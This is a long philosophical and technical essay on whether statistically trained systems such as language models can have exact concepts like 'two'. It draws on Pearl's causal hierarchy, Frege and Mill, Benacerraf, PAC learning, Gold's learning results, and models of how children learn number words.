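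Pearl had tested ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*. A captain signals to two soldiers, both fire, and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first commented on the dangers of shooting people. After several more prompts, it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+: the prisoner would still have died, because the second soldier would have fired on the same signal and one shot was enough.

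The example of the light and the buzzer shows why training on text makes a difference. A manual might say that a timer controls both, and that the buzzer stays silent if someone turns on the light by hand. A language model learns to predict the words in this sentence by association, as it does with any other text, but the sentence describes the result of an intervention. A model that predicts the manual well can therefore correctly answer whether turning on the light by hand sounds the buzzer, even though it couldn't have learned this from just watching the machine.

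Pearl told Mackenzie that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" when the data are text. He told Peterman, more accurately, that language models do not violate the restrictions, because their input already includes information from the higher levels. That information comes from people who had run experiments or read about them. The theorem still holds, but it does not show that a model trained on such text must fail at causal questions.

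Pearl's remaining reservation was that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and so no structure into which it could fit new knowledge. He said that if someone posed a problem about inoculations with the same structure as the firing squad problem, they would have to prompt it again from scratch.

This is a claim about what goes on inside the model, and a conversation with a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence for it. The hierarchy theorem doesn't establish it either, since a system that learned about causes from text could in principle also learn to represent them generally. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that ChatGPT acquires both knowledge and decision-making by imitation, and can therefore show causal reasoning without acting in the world during training.

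Matej Zečević and colleagues had given Pearl's suspicion a name in *Causal Parrots*, also from 2023. They argued that language models learn correlations between statements of causal facts and recite those facts from their training text. Pearl says something similar about the firing squad in the causaLens interview, where he calls the eventual answer a cookbook one, taken from philosophy papers.

A test can distinguish reasoning from recitation only if nobody has already written down the answers to its questions. Zhijing Jin and colleagues built such a test, CLadder, in 2023. They generated about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from small causal models, covering all three of Pearl's levels, and used a program to calculate the correct answers. Some questions used invented words so that a model could not rely on remembered facts about the world. GPT-4 answered about 62% correctly, compared with about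 50% expected from guessing. Prompting it to work through the steps of a causal calculation raised its accuracy to about 70%.

These scores suggest that GPT-4 could do some of the reasoning, but not reliably. They are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. Developers have trained these newer models with reinforcement learning to work through calculations.

Reinforcement learning also changes the kind of data that a model gets. A system that makes moves and receives the results is learning from interventions, which Pearl told Mackenzie puts it at "level one and three-fourths". His further claim that such a system can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried is too broad. Chess programs that learn by playing against themselves choose good moves in positions that are new to them, though the fitting doesn't guarantee this.

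### Pearl's position in 2026

Pearl repeated the main charge in January 2026 on Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, in the episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. He said that scaling up cannot overcome certain mathematical limitations, and that language models summarise world models that people have written down instead of discovering them from data. For example, they learn about a treatment from what doctors wrote after interpreting hospital records, not from the records themselves. Harris asked whether one could simply add the records as well. Pearl answered that causation still cannot be derived from correlation.

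That is correct for a system that has only the records. A language model could also have the medical literature, which might supply the assumption that severity came before treatment. A doctor reading the same records would similarly rely on outside knowledge for that assumption.

Pearl proposed a stricter test to Peterman, in which a system would get raw data on patients, cancer and smoking, run some experiments, and have to work as an automated scientist. He thinks today's language models could not do this without access to articles on the internet. Human scientists also learn most of what they know from books and teachers, as Pearl pointed out to Mackenzie, though he believes people start from an innate causal template. A model that failed without its reading might therefore lack such a template but still reason well about causes when it could draw on what it had read. When Peterman asked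 whether robots that ran experiments and fed the results back to a language model could supply some of what is missing, Pearl answered "Sure", but said he would still want to know how people do it.

Pearl's original phrase remains in use despite these qualifications. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* described the most advanced systems as excelling at "an advanced form of curve fitting".

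### What a fitted function can be

Pearl's argument limits what a learner can conclude from a given kind of data, but it has much less bearing on the function the learner ends up with. In the causaLens interview, he conceded that a system could answer causal questions from a list of questions and answers, and that a fitted function might one day approximate such a list, but he objected that the list would be enormous.

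If someone can leave each of 20 on-off variables alone, switch it on or switch it off, there are 3²⁰ possible combinations, or about 3.5 billion. If each variable depends directly on at most two others and there are no hidden common causes, a causal model needs at most 80 probabilities, from which a program can calculate the effect of any combination. A network has limited capacity, so it can sometimes fit the answers best by computing them from a compact model. But this may not happen, or may happen only in part, as the taxi network shows.

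Addition is a simpler case in which curve fitting gives an exact result. Suppose a program fits the formula f(x, y) = ax + by + c to three sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1. The only settings with no error are a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. The fitted function then gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the data, such as 1 + 1.

The answer to 1 + 1 depended heavily on the choice of formula. If the formula had an extra term, dxy, the three sums would leave d open, and the answer would be 2 + d. Underdetermination is therefore an obstacle to learning a particular exact rule, because the learner may end up with a different one. But every curve in the family that passes through the four points is still an exact function. "What trained networks do when they add" reports the kinds of procedure researchers have found in real networks.

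The ladder has even less bearing on the number two, because 1 + 1 = 2 is not a claim about causes. In a 2020 talk, Pearl defined "deep understanding" as the ability to handle all three levels of causal question. A pocket calculator can't handle any of them, yet its procedure for adding is exact. Whether its digits stand for numbers is a separate question, which neither the ladder nor the theorem answers.

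## In what sense the concept "two" is certain

Premise 2 is that some meanings, above all that of "two", are exact and certain. "Two" does have a sharp boundary, and 1 + 1 = 2 is as good an example of a necessary truth as any. But people are often unsure of sums and get them wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether the word "two" refers to any particular object.

### "Exactly two" in logic

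First-order logic is a formal language with variables, predicates, an identity sign and symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It also has ∃x, which means "there is at least one thing x such that", and ∀x, which means "for every thing x". It needs no numerals to express how many cups are on a table. If Fx means "x is a cup on the table", then "there are exactly two cups on the table" becomes

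∃x ∃y [Fx ∧ Fy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y))]

In words, x and y are cups on the table, they are different, and every cup on the table is one or the other. If there is only one cup, the condition x ≠ y fails, and if there are three, the last condition fails. The formula contains no probabilities, and there are no borderline cases as long as it is clear what counts as a cup.

The method works for any whole number. In *What Numbers Could Not Be*, Benacerraf (1965) applies it to "There are seventeen lions in the zoo", replacing the word "seventeen" with seventeen variables and 136 statements that one lion is not another.

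A version of 1 + 1 = 2 also follows from logic alone. Suppose exactly one thing, a, is F, exactly one thing, b, is G, and nothing is both. Then a and b must be different, since nothing is both, and anything that is F or G must be a or b. So exactly two things are F or G, whatever F and G mean.

### Mill's pebbles

John Stuart Mill thought that people know arithmetic from experience. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he argued that "two pebbles and one pebble" and "three pebbles" describe the same pebbles in different arrangements, and that people have observed since early childhood that one arrangement can always become the other. He thought arithmetic seems unlike other sciences only because it generalises about everything countable.

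Mill also thought that sums seem necessary because people cannot imagine the opposite of what they have always experienced. Educated people had once been unable to imagine anyone living on the far side of the Earth, though people did live there.

Frege attacked this account in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). According to *Psychologism* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that no physical fact corresponds to the number 0 or to 777,864. He also argued that a heap of things has no number of its own, because there is no single right way to divide it. A pack of playing cards, for instance, is one pack or 52 cards. People can also count things that are not physical, such as the solutions of an equation.

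Mill admitted that sums about quantities hold only if the units are equal. A pound and a pound may not make two pounds if one is a troy pound, which is lighter than the ordinary one. Frege replied that Mill confused the laws of arithmetic with their applications. For example, a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes slightly less than two litres. If 1 + 1 = 2 were a generalisation about what happens when people combine things, this would be an exception to it. Chemists instead conclude that the volumes of these liquids do not simply add.

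Frege did allow that people may need experience to learn arithmetic. His point was that experience does not justify it. A child may learn from pebbles that 1 + 1 = 2, but the usual proof makes no mention of them. It writes S for "the next number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0, and defines addition by two rules:

a + 0 = a
a + Sb = S(a + b)

Then S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, by the second rule and then the first.

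This distinction weakens Saba's claim that learning an absolutely true fact from data would take infinitely many examples. Someone might arrive at the two rules after a handful of examples, and the sum would then follow from the rules, even though no finite number of pebbles could prove a law about all numbers. Whether a learner would arrive at those rules rather than others is a separate problem.

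In his larger project of deriving arithmetic from logic, Frege later relied on an axiom called Basic Law V. Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that this axiom leads to a contradiction, and *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that it failed to be a logical principle. The axioms mathematicians now use for arithmetic require infinitely many numbers to exist, so a follower of Mill can still ask what justifies them. But neither the proof about F and G nor Frege's objections to the pebbles depend on Basic Law V.

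Neither view does much to support critics of trained models. If Mill was right, people also learn arithmetic by generalising from data, and 1 + 1 = 2 is not certain in the sense of being necessary. If Frege was right, the sum is necessary, but it is equally necessary for everyone, however they learned to add.

### Laws of logic and habits of thought

Many German philosophers of the late nineteenth century treated logic as a branch of psychology, a view now called psychologism. Mill had leaned towards this view earlier. He held that we arrive at the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true by generalising from our experience that belief and disbelief exclude each other.

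Frege's main objection was that this confuses being true with being taken to be true. Psychology can discover when people accept a statement or an inference, but that doesn't show that the statement is true or the inference valid. Even if everyone came to believe that 1 + 1 = 3, it would still be false.

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, criticised Frege from a psychological standpoint in an 1891 book, which Frege reviewed harshly three years later. By the time of *Logical Investigations* (1900), Husserl had changed his mind, and he argued against psychologism in far more detail than Frege had. He argued that psychological laws are inexact and that experience can only make them probable. If logic rested on them, it too would be merely probable, as would the claim that all knowledge is merely probable, and so on without end. According to Seron's *The Ideality of Logic*, the central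 point is that inexact knowledge cannot provide a foundation for exact knowledge.

This is close to premise 3, that what is only probable cannot amount to what is exact. But Husserl was writing about human minds. He concluded from the inexactness of psychology that the laws of logic do not describe mental processes, not that people are unable to think logically. He gave the example of a calculating machine, whose movements an engineer would explain by the laws of mechanics, not arithmetic. The laws of arithmetic still determine whether its answers are right.

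As with the carton of eggs, a person's confidence in a sum is separate from whether the sum is necessarily true. Someone who adds 7,643 and 8,978 in their head and gets 16,621 might reasonably be only 95% sure of the answer, even though it is a necessary truth. Grasping a sum does not require a credence of 1, since most people have less than that in most of the sums they grasp.

### Estimating without counting

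People can tell roughly how many things they are looking at without counting them. Psychologists call this ability the approximate number sense, and infants and many animals also have it. In a typical experiment, two groups of dots appear too briefly to count, and the subject has to choose the one with more dots.

How often people get this wrong depends on the ratio between the numbers. One common model treats each estimate of a number n as a draw from a bell curve centred on n, with a spread (standard deviation) of w × n. For adults, w is often around 0.15, though it varies between people and experiments. The probability of choosing the wrong group is then

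P(error) = Φ(−|m − n| / (w√(m² + n²)))

where m and n are the two numbers and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With w = 0.15, the model predicts the following:

| Numbers of dots | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.1% |
| 20 and 40 | 0.1% |
| 8 and 12 | 3% |
| 10 and 11 | 33% |
| 20 and 22 | 33% |

Infants are less precise. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke reported in 2000 that six-month-olds who had grown bored with displays of 8 dots looked longer when the number changed to 16, but not when it changed to 12.

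In 2004, Pierre Pica and colleagues tested adults who spoke Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with few number words. They compared large groups of dots about as accurately as a French control group did, but had trouble with exact subtraction when the numbers were above about four. Apart from the words for one and two, they used their number words for approximate quantities.

More precise estimates would not amount to an exact concept. Even with w = 0.01, the model predicts errors in about 24% of comparisons between 100 and 101 dots. Counting is exact because each object gets one number word, so one extra object always changes the result. A creature with only the approximate number sense would therefore fit the critic's description of a system without exact number concepts.

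The number two may not depend on this sense at all. People recognise groups of up to three or four objects quickly and almost without error, and many psychologists attribute this to a separate ability to keep track of individual objects. The section "Whether an exact concept can be learned from examples" covers how children get from these abilities to the meanings of number words.

Adults who know exact arithmetic also still show traces of estimation. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found in 1967 that people take longer to pick the larger of two digits when the digits are close, such as 8 and 9, than when they are far apart, such as 2 and 9. This difference in speed reflects how people compare numbers, and doesn't suggest that they think 9 is only roughly greater than 8.

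### Better and worse odd numbers

In the 1970s, psychologists found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A sparrow, for instance, seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Rosch and Mervis report that people's ratings of examples are reliable and predict how they perform on other tasks. Many researchers took such results as evidence that concepts themselves are graded, so that a thing belongs to a category to the degree that it resembles a typical case.

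Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tried the same method on concepts that have strict definitions. Their subjects rated examples on a seven-point scale, with 1 as the best. Among odd numbers, 3 averaged 1.6 and 447 averaged 3.7. Subjects were also quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category.

In a further experiment, subjects first decided whether membership in each category came in degrees. They said that a number is either odd or not, but then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. If people give graded ratings for a concept they regard as all or nothing, such ratings cannot by themselves show that a concept is graded. The ratings may partly measure how familiar an example is or how easily people recognise it.

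Thirty years later, Lupyan (2013) found in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* that people also give wrong answers. Some classified 798 as odd, and many said that scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, were not triangles. The errors occurred even without time pressure, at different levels of education, and among people who could state the full definition. Almost all adults know that only the last digit determines whether a number is even, as Barncard (2013) notes in a University of Wisconsin–Madison report on the study. The mistake about 798 probably comes from its first two digits, which are odd.

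A sizeable minority also believed that 400 is more even than 798. They may have meant only that 400 is a better example of an even number. But if they meant it literally, the agreement that Armstrong and colleagues found is not universal.

Lupyan concluded that human thinking only approximates rules and never completely ignores irrelevant details of the input. This may well be true of how people classify numbers, but it doesn't follow that their concept of an even number is approximate. Calling 798 odd is a mistake by the person's own definition, and most people would correct themselves once they looked at the last digit. If "even" meant whatever a person called even, they would have no mistake to correct. The evidence supports distinguishing an exact concept, which sets the standard for a correct answer, from the graded and fallible way people apply it.

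Lupyan could reply that if nobody's thinking follows the rule exactly, it is unclear in what sense people have the rule at all. He raises a similar question in Medical Xpress' *Understanding the difference between 'human smart' and 'computer smart'* (2013), where he asks how people ever overcome limitations that seem inherent to the way neurons compute. They probably do so partly by counting, working on paper and checking one another's work. In any case, people can make graded errors and still have an exact concept, so the same kind of error in a neural network would not be enough to show that it lacks one.

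### Which object is the number two?

If "two" is a name, it should be possible to say what it names. Many mathematicians identify numbers with sets, which are collections of objects, because set theory can then serve as a foundation for all of mathematics. Benacerraf imagined two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Each is then told which sets the numbers are, but their fathers choose different ones. Here ∅ is the empty set, and curly brackets enclose the members of a set:

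| Number | Ernie's set | Johnny's set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Ernie gets the next number by adding the current set to its own members. Johnny gets it by making a new set whose only member is the current set. Both children can prove the usual laws of arithmetic and count marbles correctly, but they disagree about how many members 2 has and whether 1 is a member of 3. Ernie's 3 contains 1, while the only member of Johnny's 3 is 2.

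The two sets for 2 are different, so they cannot both be the number 2. Benacerraf found nothing in how people use number words that favours either, and he thought it absurd to suppose that one was correct for no reason anyone could give. He concluded that numbers are not sets.

Frege identified 2 with the class of all pairs, but as Benacerraf notes, no consistent theory can combine such a class with the usual principles about sets. Steinhart, in *Why Numbers are Sets*, defends Ernie's kind of definition, which mathematicians usually start at 0 = ∅. He argues, among other things, that it makes each number the set of all smaller numbers and extends smoothly to infinite numbers. These are good reasons for mathematicians to adopt the definition, but less convincing evidence about what a shopkeeper who has never heard of sets refers to by "two".

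Benacerraf proposed that only a number's position in the series matters. To be the number 3 is to come after 2 and before 4, and any object could fill that position, much as any mark in the right place can serve as the 3 on a ruler. "The number words do not have single referents," he wrote. This idea became one of the starting points of structuralism. *Mathematical Structuralism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes structuralism as the thesis that mathematical objects have no intrinsic nature and that only their relations to one another matter.

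For premise 2, this means that "two" can have an exact meaning without naming a particular object. Ernie and Johnny agree that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 2 is even, and they agree on whether there are two cups on the table. They disagree only about questions specific to set theory. The logical formula for "exactly two" also contains no term for a number.

### Numbers beyond the numerals

A harder problem comes from within logic. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of first-order axioms for arithmetic, includes the two rules for addition. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are one model of these axioms, meaning that all the axioms are true of them, but there are other models too.

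We can see why by adding a new name, c, to the language, along with the infinite list of statements c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. Any finite selection from this list rules out only finitely many numbers, so c can stand for one of the remaining ordinary numbers. According to the compactness theorem of logic, a set of sentences has a model if every finite selection from it has one. So the axioms have a model in which c is larger than every ordinary number. Adding every true first-order sentence about numbers to the axioms would not exclude such a model, because the same argument still applies.

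Such non-standard models do not change the number two. In all of them, 2 is the number after the number after 0, the only smaller numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 2. The extra elements come after all the ordinary numbers. But the axioms do not settle which things are numbers, and therefore do not settle what "plus" means as an operation on all of them.

Structuralism does not solve this problem as easily as it solved the one about sets. Ernie's and Johnny's numbers have the same structure, but a non-standard model has a different one, because some of its elements have infinitely many others below them. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that a stronger axiom, which covers every set of numbers, leaves only one possible structure. A sceptic can then ask what determines the meaning of "every set".

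Benacerraf also required that people be able to work out in finitely many steps which of two numbers is greater. Requiring that they be able to calculate sums as well would rule out every non-standard model whose elements can be listed one after another, because Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can compute addition in such a model. The remaining objection is that "program" and "finitely many steps" already involve the idea of a finite number, which the axioms failed to capture.

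The case that "two" has determinate content is strong, which makes the critics' favourite example an unusually safe one. The case for "plus" or "number" depends on how one answers the sceptic. The philosopher James Ross holds that adding must be fully determinate, a claim that "The argument that exact thought cannot be physical" examines.

### Heaps and games

"Two" has a sharp boundary, which most words lack. For example, ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap, and taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Applying this principle 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. No such argument works for "exactly two cups", because taking away one cup leaves only one.

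Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, think "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. Others hold that some piles are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not heaps. If so, "There are exactly two heaps in the yard" can also have borderline cases, even though "two" is exact. Counting requires deciding what to count as one thing, and that decision may be vague.

The word "game" is loose in another way. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that board games, ball games and a child throwing a ball against a wall share no single feature that makes them all games. They resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do.

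In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg measured how unsettled such categories can be. They asked 30 Princeton undergraduates whether various things belonged to certain categories, and asked again about a month later. At first, 16 said that a stroke is a disease and 14 said it is not. By the second session, 11 had changed their minds. Unlike someone who had called 798 odd, these students could not settle the question with a definition they already accepted.

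The argument from exactness therefore applies only to a small part of the language, namely number words, logical words such as "all" and "not", and terms with strict definitions, such as "triangle", "checkmate" and "two-thirds majority". Even if the argument worked for these, a trained model could still grasp "heap", "game" and "disease". It also does not support Saba's more general claim that a listener must recover the "one and only one thought" behind a sentence. When someone mentions a heap in the yard, there may be no single exact thought to recover.

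Vague words raise the question of what fixes a meaning. Something has to make "heap" apply to heaps in general and not, for example, only to heaps that people pile up before 2100. The same problem arises for "two", and for people as well as machines.

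## Whether an exact concept can be learned from examples

If "two" has an exact meaning, a system that learns it from examples must arrive at a rule that is right in every case. Walid Saba argues that no statistical method can do this. He points to learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples a learner needs, which guarantees only that the result will be "probably approximately correct".

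### Saba's argument

In The Gradient, Saba accepts that such results are good enough for summarising a text or listing its topics, where no single answer is right. But he thinks understanding requires an absolutely correct interpretation. Suppose someone asks a database for retired BBC reporters who were based in Eastern Europe during the Cold War. The system has to work out that "during the Cold War" describes when the reporters were there, and that any country in the region counts. A mistake on either point produces the wrong list.

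In Communications of the ACM, he gives two reasons for his claim that learning a fact from data would take infinitely many examples. His first reason is that people vary in how well they play the guitar, but everyone who knows that the circumference of a circle is 2πr knows the same thing. To reach the same truth from separate experiences, he says, each person would have to experience everything. His second reason is that the claim follows from learning theory. He thinks people discover or deduce such truths, or have them in their genes.

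But Saba also says that people learn many facts by being told them. Language models are also trained on textbooks that state the formula for a circle. Only a learner who had to work out the formula by measuring circles could need infinitely many examples, and even that learner might not.

### What the theory promises

The theory of probably approximately correct learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). A learner receives random examples from some source and chooses a rule, which then has to work on further cases from the same source. The rule may fail on a small share of those cases, hence "approximately", and the learner may occasionally miss a good enough rule because its examples were unrepresentative, hence "probably". Valiant also required the learner to finish in a feasible number of steps.

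Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn that holds a huge number of marbles of S different types. The goal is to draw a sample in which any missing types together make up less than 1% of the marbles in the urn. He proved that 200 × (S + ln 100) draws give a better than 99% chance of this, whatever the proportions of the types. For ten types, that is 2,921 draws.

An "approximately correct" rule is wrong in a small share of cases, rather than slightly off in every case. For example, a rule for identifying even numbers that fails in 1% of cases gives exactly the right answer in the other 99%.

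The number of examples a learner needs depends on how many rules it is choosing between. Let |H| be the number of candidate rules, one of which is correct. A rule that fails in a share ε of cases, or more, agrees with a random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). Since there are fewer than |H| such rules, the chance that any of them survives all m examples is less than |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

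m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

As Saba points out, m grows without limit as ε approaches zero. But a learner can get an exact result without setting ε to zero.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules and only 100 possible inputs, all equally likely. A wrong rule must fail on at least one input, so it fails in at least 1% of cases. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives 100 × (6.91 + 4.61), or about 1,150 examples. After that many, there is a 99% chance that only the exact rule is left.

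Saba could reply that a learner who has drawn 1,150 times from 100 inputs has almost certainly seen all of them, and so could have just memorised the answers. Fitting a formula to sums, as in "Machine learning as curve fitting", avoids this problem. Suppose the candidates are the 961 formulas of the form ax + by where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 30. Addition is the one with a = 1 and b = 1. The inputs are the million pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000.

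Two different formulas agree on at most 1,000 of these pairs, because for each x there is at most one y that gives the same result in both. The probability that a wrong formula fits one random example is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, and the probability that it fits two is at most 1 in a million. With 960 wrong formulas, the chance that any of them fits both examples is below 0.1%. A learner who has seen two of the million sums almost certainly has the formula for addition, which is also exact for larger numbers. The remaining uncertainty is whether the learner found the right formula, which is one of the four places where probability can enter.

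This works because the list of candidates is short and its members differ widely. With infinitely many inputs, a finite set of examples again fits more than one rule. If the list also included a rule that adds normally but gives 5 whenever both numbers have more than 30 digits, everyday sums would never distinguish it from addition. "What makes 'plus' mean addition" discusses such rules. As Kim and Kang note, Valiant's theory is meant to control error, not to find rules that never fail, and it assumes that all the cases come independently from the same source. It therefore gives no guarantee for a learner trained on short sums and then given long ones.

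Saba is right that the theory doesn't guarantee an exact rule for all numbers, but exact learning is still possible, and in the example with 961 formulas it is very likely.

### Gold's endless examples

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives an endless supply of examples and guesses the rule after each one. The learner "identifies" the rule "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

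A simple method can learn addition exactly from examples. The learner puts the candidate rules in a list, which may be infinite, and always guesses the first one that fits every example so far. Any wrong rule listed before addition gives a wrong answer to some sum, and the learner drops the rule once that sum turns up. Only finitely many rules come before addition, so after finitely many examples the learner reaches addition or a rule that always gives the same answers. This assumes that every sum turns up eventually and that the learner can calculate what each rule predicts.

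The learner reaches the exact rule after a finite number of examples, but the supply of examples has to be endless because nobody can say in advance how many will be enough. Saba conflates these two points. The learner also gets no confirmation that it has reached the exact rule, so its rule can be exact while its confidence remains below certainty.

Gold is better known for a negative result about language. A child mostly hears correct sentences and isn't given a list of incorrect ones. Suppose the language could be any finite collection of sentences, or one particular infinite collection that includes them all. If the learner settles on the infinite collection after hearing some sentences, it is wrong if those were the only sentences in the language. If it never settles on the infinite collection, it fails when that collection is correct.

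Yang and Piantadosi (2022) nevertheless report in *One model for the learning of language* that a general-purpose learner can acquire key structures of natural language from relatively few sentences. Gold's result rules out a method that is certain to work for every language in such a class, but a learner can still succeed with the languages it is given. The difficulty Gold identified doesn't arise for sums, because the example 2 + 3 = 5 excludes every rule that gives a different answer for 2 + 3.

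### How children learn number words

Children begin to recite number words at about age two, long before they know what most of them mean. Psychologists test which words a child understands with a task that Karen Wynn popularized, in which an adult asks the child for a particular number of objects.

*The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* describes the usual progress. At first a child can reliably give one object, but not two or more. Some months later the child can also give two, then three and sometimes four. Psychologists call these children one-knowers, two-knowers and so on. When someone asks a two-knower for five objects, the child typically grabs a handful, even if the child can count to ten aloud.

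At around three and a half, many children appear to work out the meanings of all the remaining number words in their counting list at once. They start to count objects out, and they know that the last word they reach gives the number of objects. Psychologists call these children cardinal-principle knowers.

The stages may be less clear-cut than this suggests. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* cites experiments in which children knew something about the number just above their level. *The Enigma of Number* (Ramscar, Dye and colleagues, 2011) showed in simulations that a learning system that changes gradually can produce sudden jumps in performance, so a jump does not prove that a child has just discovered a rule.

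### A statistical learner that counts

In *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) built a computer model of this process. In the model, the meaning of the number words is a small program that takes a set of objects and returns a word. The learner has to work out which program the speakers around it use.

The model builds its programs from 15 basic operations. Three test whether a set has exactly one, two or three members. Others remove an object from a set, combine statements with "and", "or" and "not", or find the next word in the memorised list. A program can also apply itself to a smaller set, which programmers call recursion. The model can combine these operations in infinitely many ways, most of which are useless for counting.

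Some of the possible programs give these words for sets of different sizes:

| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-knower | one | two | – | – | – | – |
| Three-knower | one | two | three | – | – | – |
| Counting | one | two | three | four | five | six |
| Restarts after five | one | two | three | four | five | one |

The counting program is short. If the set has one member, it returns "one". Otherwise it removes an object, applies itself to the rest and returns the number word after that result. For three cups, it removes two, one at a time, returns "one" for the last cup, and then moves up the list of number words to "two" and "three".

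The learner weighs the programs using Bayes' rule:

P(program | data) ∝ P(program) × P(data | program)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is higher for shorter programs and includes an extra penalty for recursion. The second factor is higher for programs that fit what the learner has heard.

The data are sets paired with number words, with each word about as common as it is in speech to young children. Some of the pairs are deliberately wrong. In the main simulation, the learner hears the correct word with probability 0.775 and each of the nine other words with probability 0.025. If a program gives no word for a set, all ten count as equally likely, at 0.1 each, so giving no word is better than giving a wrong one.

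If the learner hears "five" while looking at five ducks, the odds shift towards counting by a factor of 7.75, because the counting program gives this word a probability of 0.775 and the three-knower program gives it 0.1. If the speaker wrongly says "eight", the odds shift the other way by a factor of 4. Averaged over correct and incorrect words, each set of four or more favours counting by a factor of about 3.6. Roughly 20 such sets outweigh the simulation's penalty for recursion, which is about 1 in 72 billion, ignoring differences in the programs' length.

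Because large sets are rare in the data, the learner first settles on a program that handles only "one", then adds "two" and "three", and finally switches to counting. After 200 examples, the best counting program had a probability of about 39%, and the two ranked next also counted correctly. A program that handled only "one", "two" and "three" had a probability of about 1 in 150,000.

The order of the stages matches what psychologists see in children, but the timing is weaker evidence, since it depends on the penalty for recursion. Without the extra penalty, the learner starts counting soon after learning "one". With a much heavier penalty, it stays at "four" for a long time. Piantadosi and colleagues report that a wide range of penalties between these extremes produces the observed pattern. They don't claim that children search for programs the way their computer did.

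The more important point for the argument about exactness is that a statistical learner can arrive at an exact procedure. More than a fifth of the words the learner heard were wrong, and it never became completely certain, yet the counting program it learned returns exact number words. Saba also argues in The Gradient that machine learning compresses data, while understanding requires expanding a brief sentence to include everything the speaker left unsaid. The counting program does both, because it sums up hundreds of examples in one line and, when run, gives the word for sets the learner has never seen.

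However, the model searches for programs directly and isn't a neural network. The result doesn't show that training on log loss would lead to such a program, but it does refute the claim that learning from probabilities can never produce an exact rule.

### Whether the learner already had the concept

The psychologist Susan Carey had proposed that children get from "three" to the other numbers by noticing the pattern that each next word goes with one more object. She called this bootstrapping. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, objected that the pattern isn't enough. They imagined twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the words up to "nine", know what the first three mean and have both noticed the pattern. Fran then learns to go on in the usual way, but a parent teaches Jan to start again after "nine", so she calls ten cookies "none" and eleven cookies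 "one".

Jan still follows the pattern, since one more cookie always takes her to the next word in her sequence, but her numbers repeat in a cycle. Rips and colleagues say that to rule this out, a child must know that the sequence has a first term that never recurs, that no two terms share the same next term, and that every term can be reached from the first. They argue that a child who knows all this already has the concept of a natural number and no longer needs to bootstrap it.

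They see this as different from the usual case of several rules fitting the same data. The next word after "nine" isn't defined for either twin until the twins learn to go on, so before then they aren't choosing between "ten" and "none".

Piantadosi and colleagues replied by including programs that repeat the number words in a cycle among those their model could learn. With ordinary data, the model rejected these programs because they are longer and give the wrong words for large sets. When the number words in the data restarted after five, it learned the circular system. So the model had no built-in rule against repeating numbers. Piantadosi and colleagues also quote a child, D.S., who said that the numbers went up to "million and ninety-nine" and then began again at zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, D.S. wished there were such a number but was sure there wasn't.

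Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013) later pointed out in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?* that what the model learns about the words "one" to "ten" is consistent with numbers that stop at ten or loop back to one. The model's program relies on the list of number words, and the model doesn't learn whether that list goes on. Piantadosi and colleagues had conceded this, but suggested that the same method could help, since the simplest conclusion after "next" has produced a new word fifty times is that it always will.

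English numerals follow a pattern that a child could learn, since the endings of "twenty-one" and "twenty-two" repeat in "thirty-one" and "thirty-two". If children get the idea of an endless sequence from such patterns, the 2006 objection shows that the important learning happens there and not in the step Carey described, but it doesn't rule out learning.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a more general objection. He argued that learning a concept means forming and confirming a hypothesis about what it applies to. But a learner can only form a hypothesis it can already represent, so learning never adds to what the learner can express. Fodor thought that most everyday concepts, even "carburettor", aren't built from simpler ones, so he concluded that they must be innate. Rips and colleagues think the counting model fits Fodor's view, because it only recombines the 15 operations it starts with.

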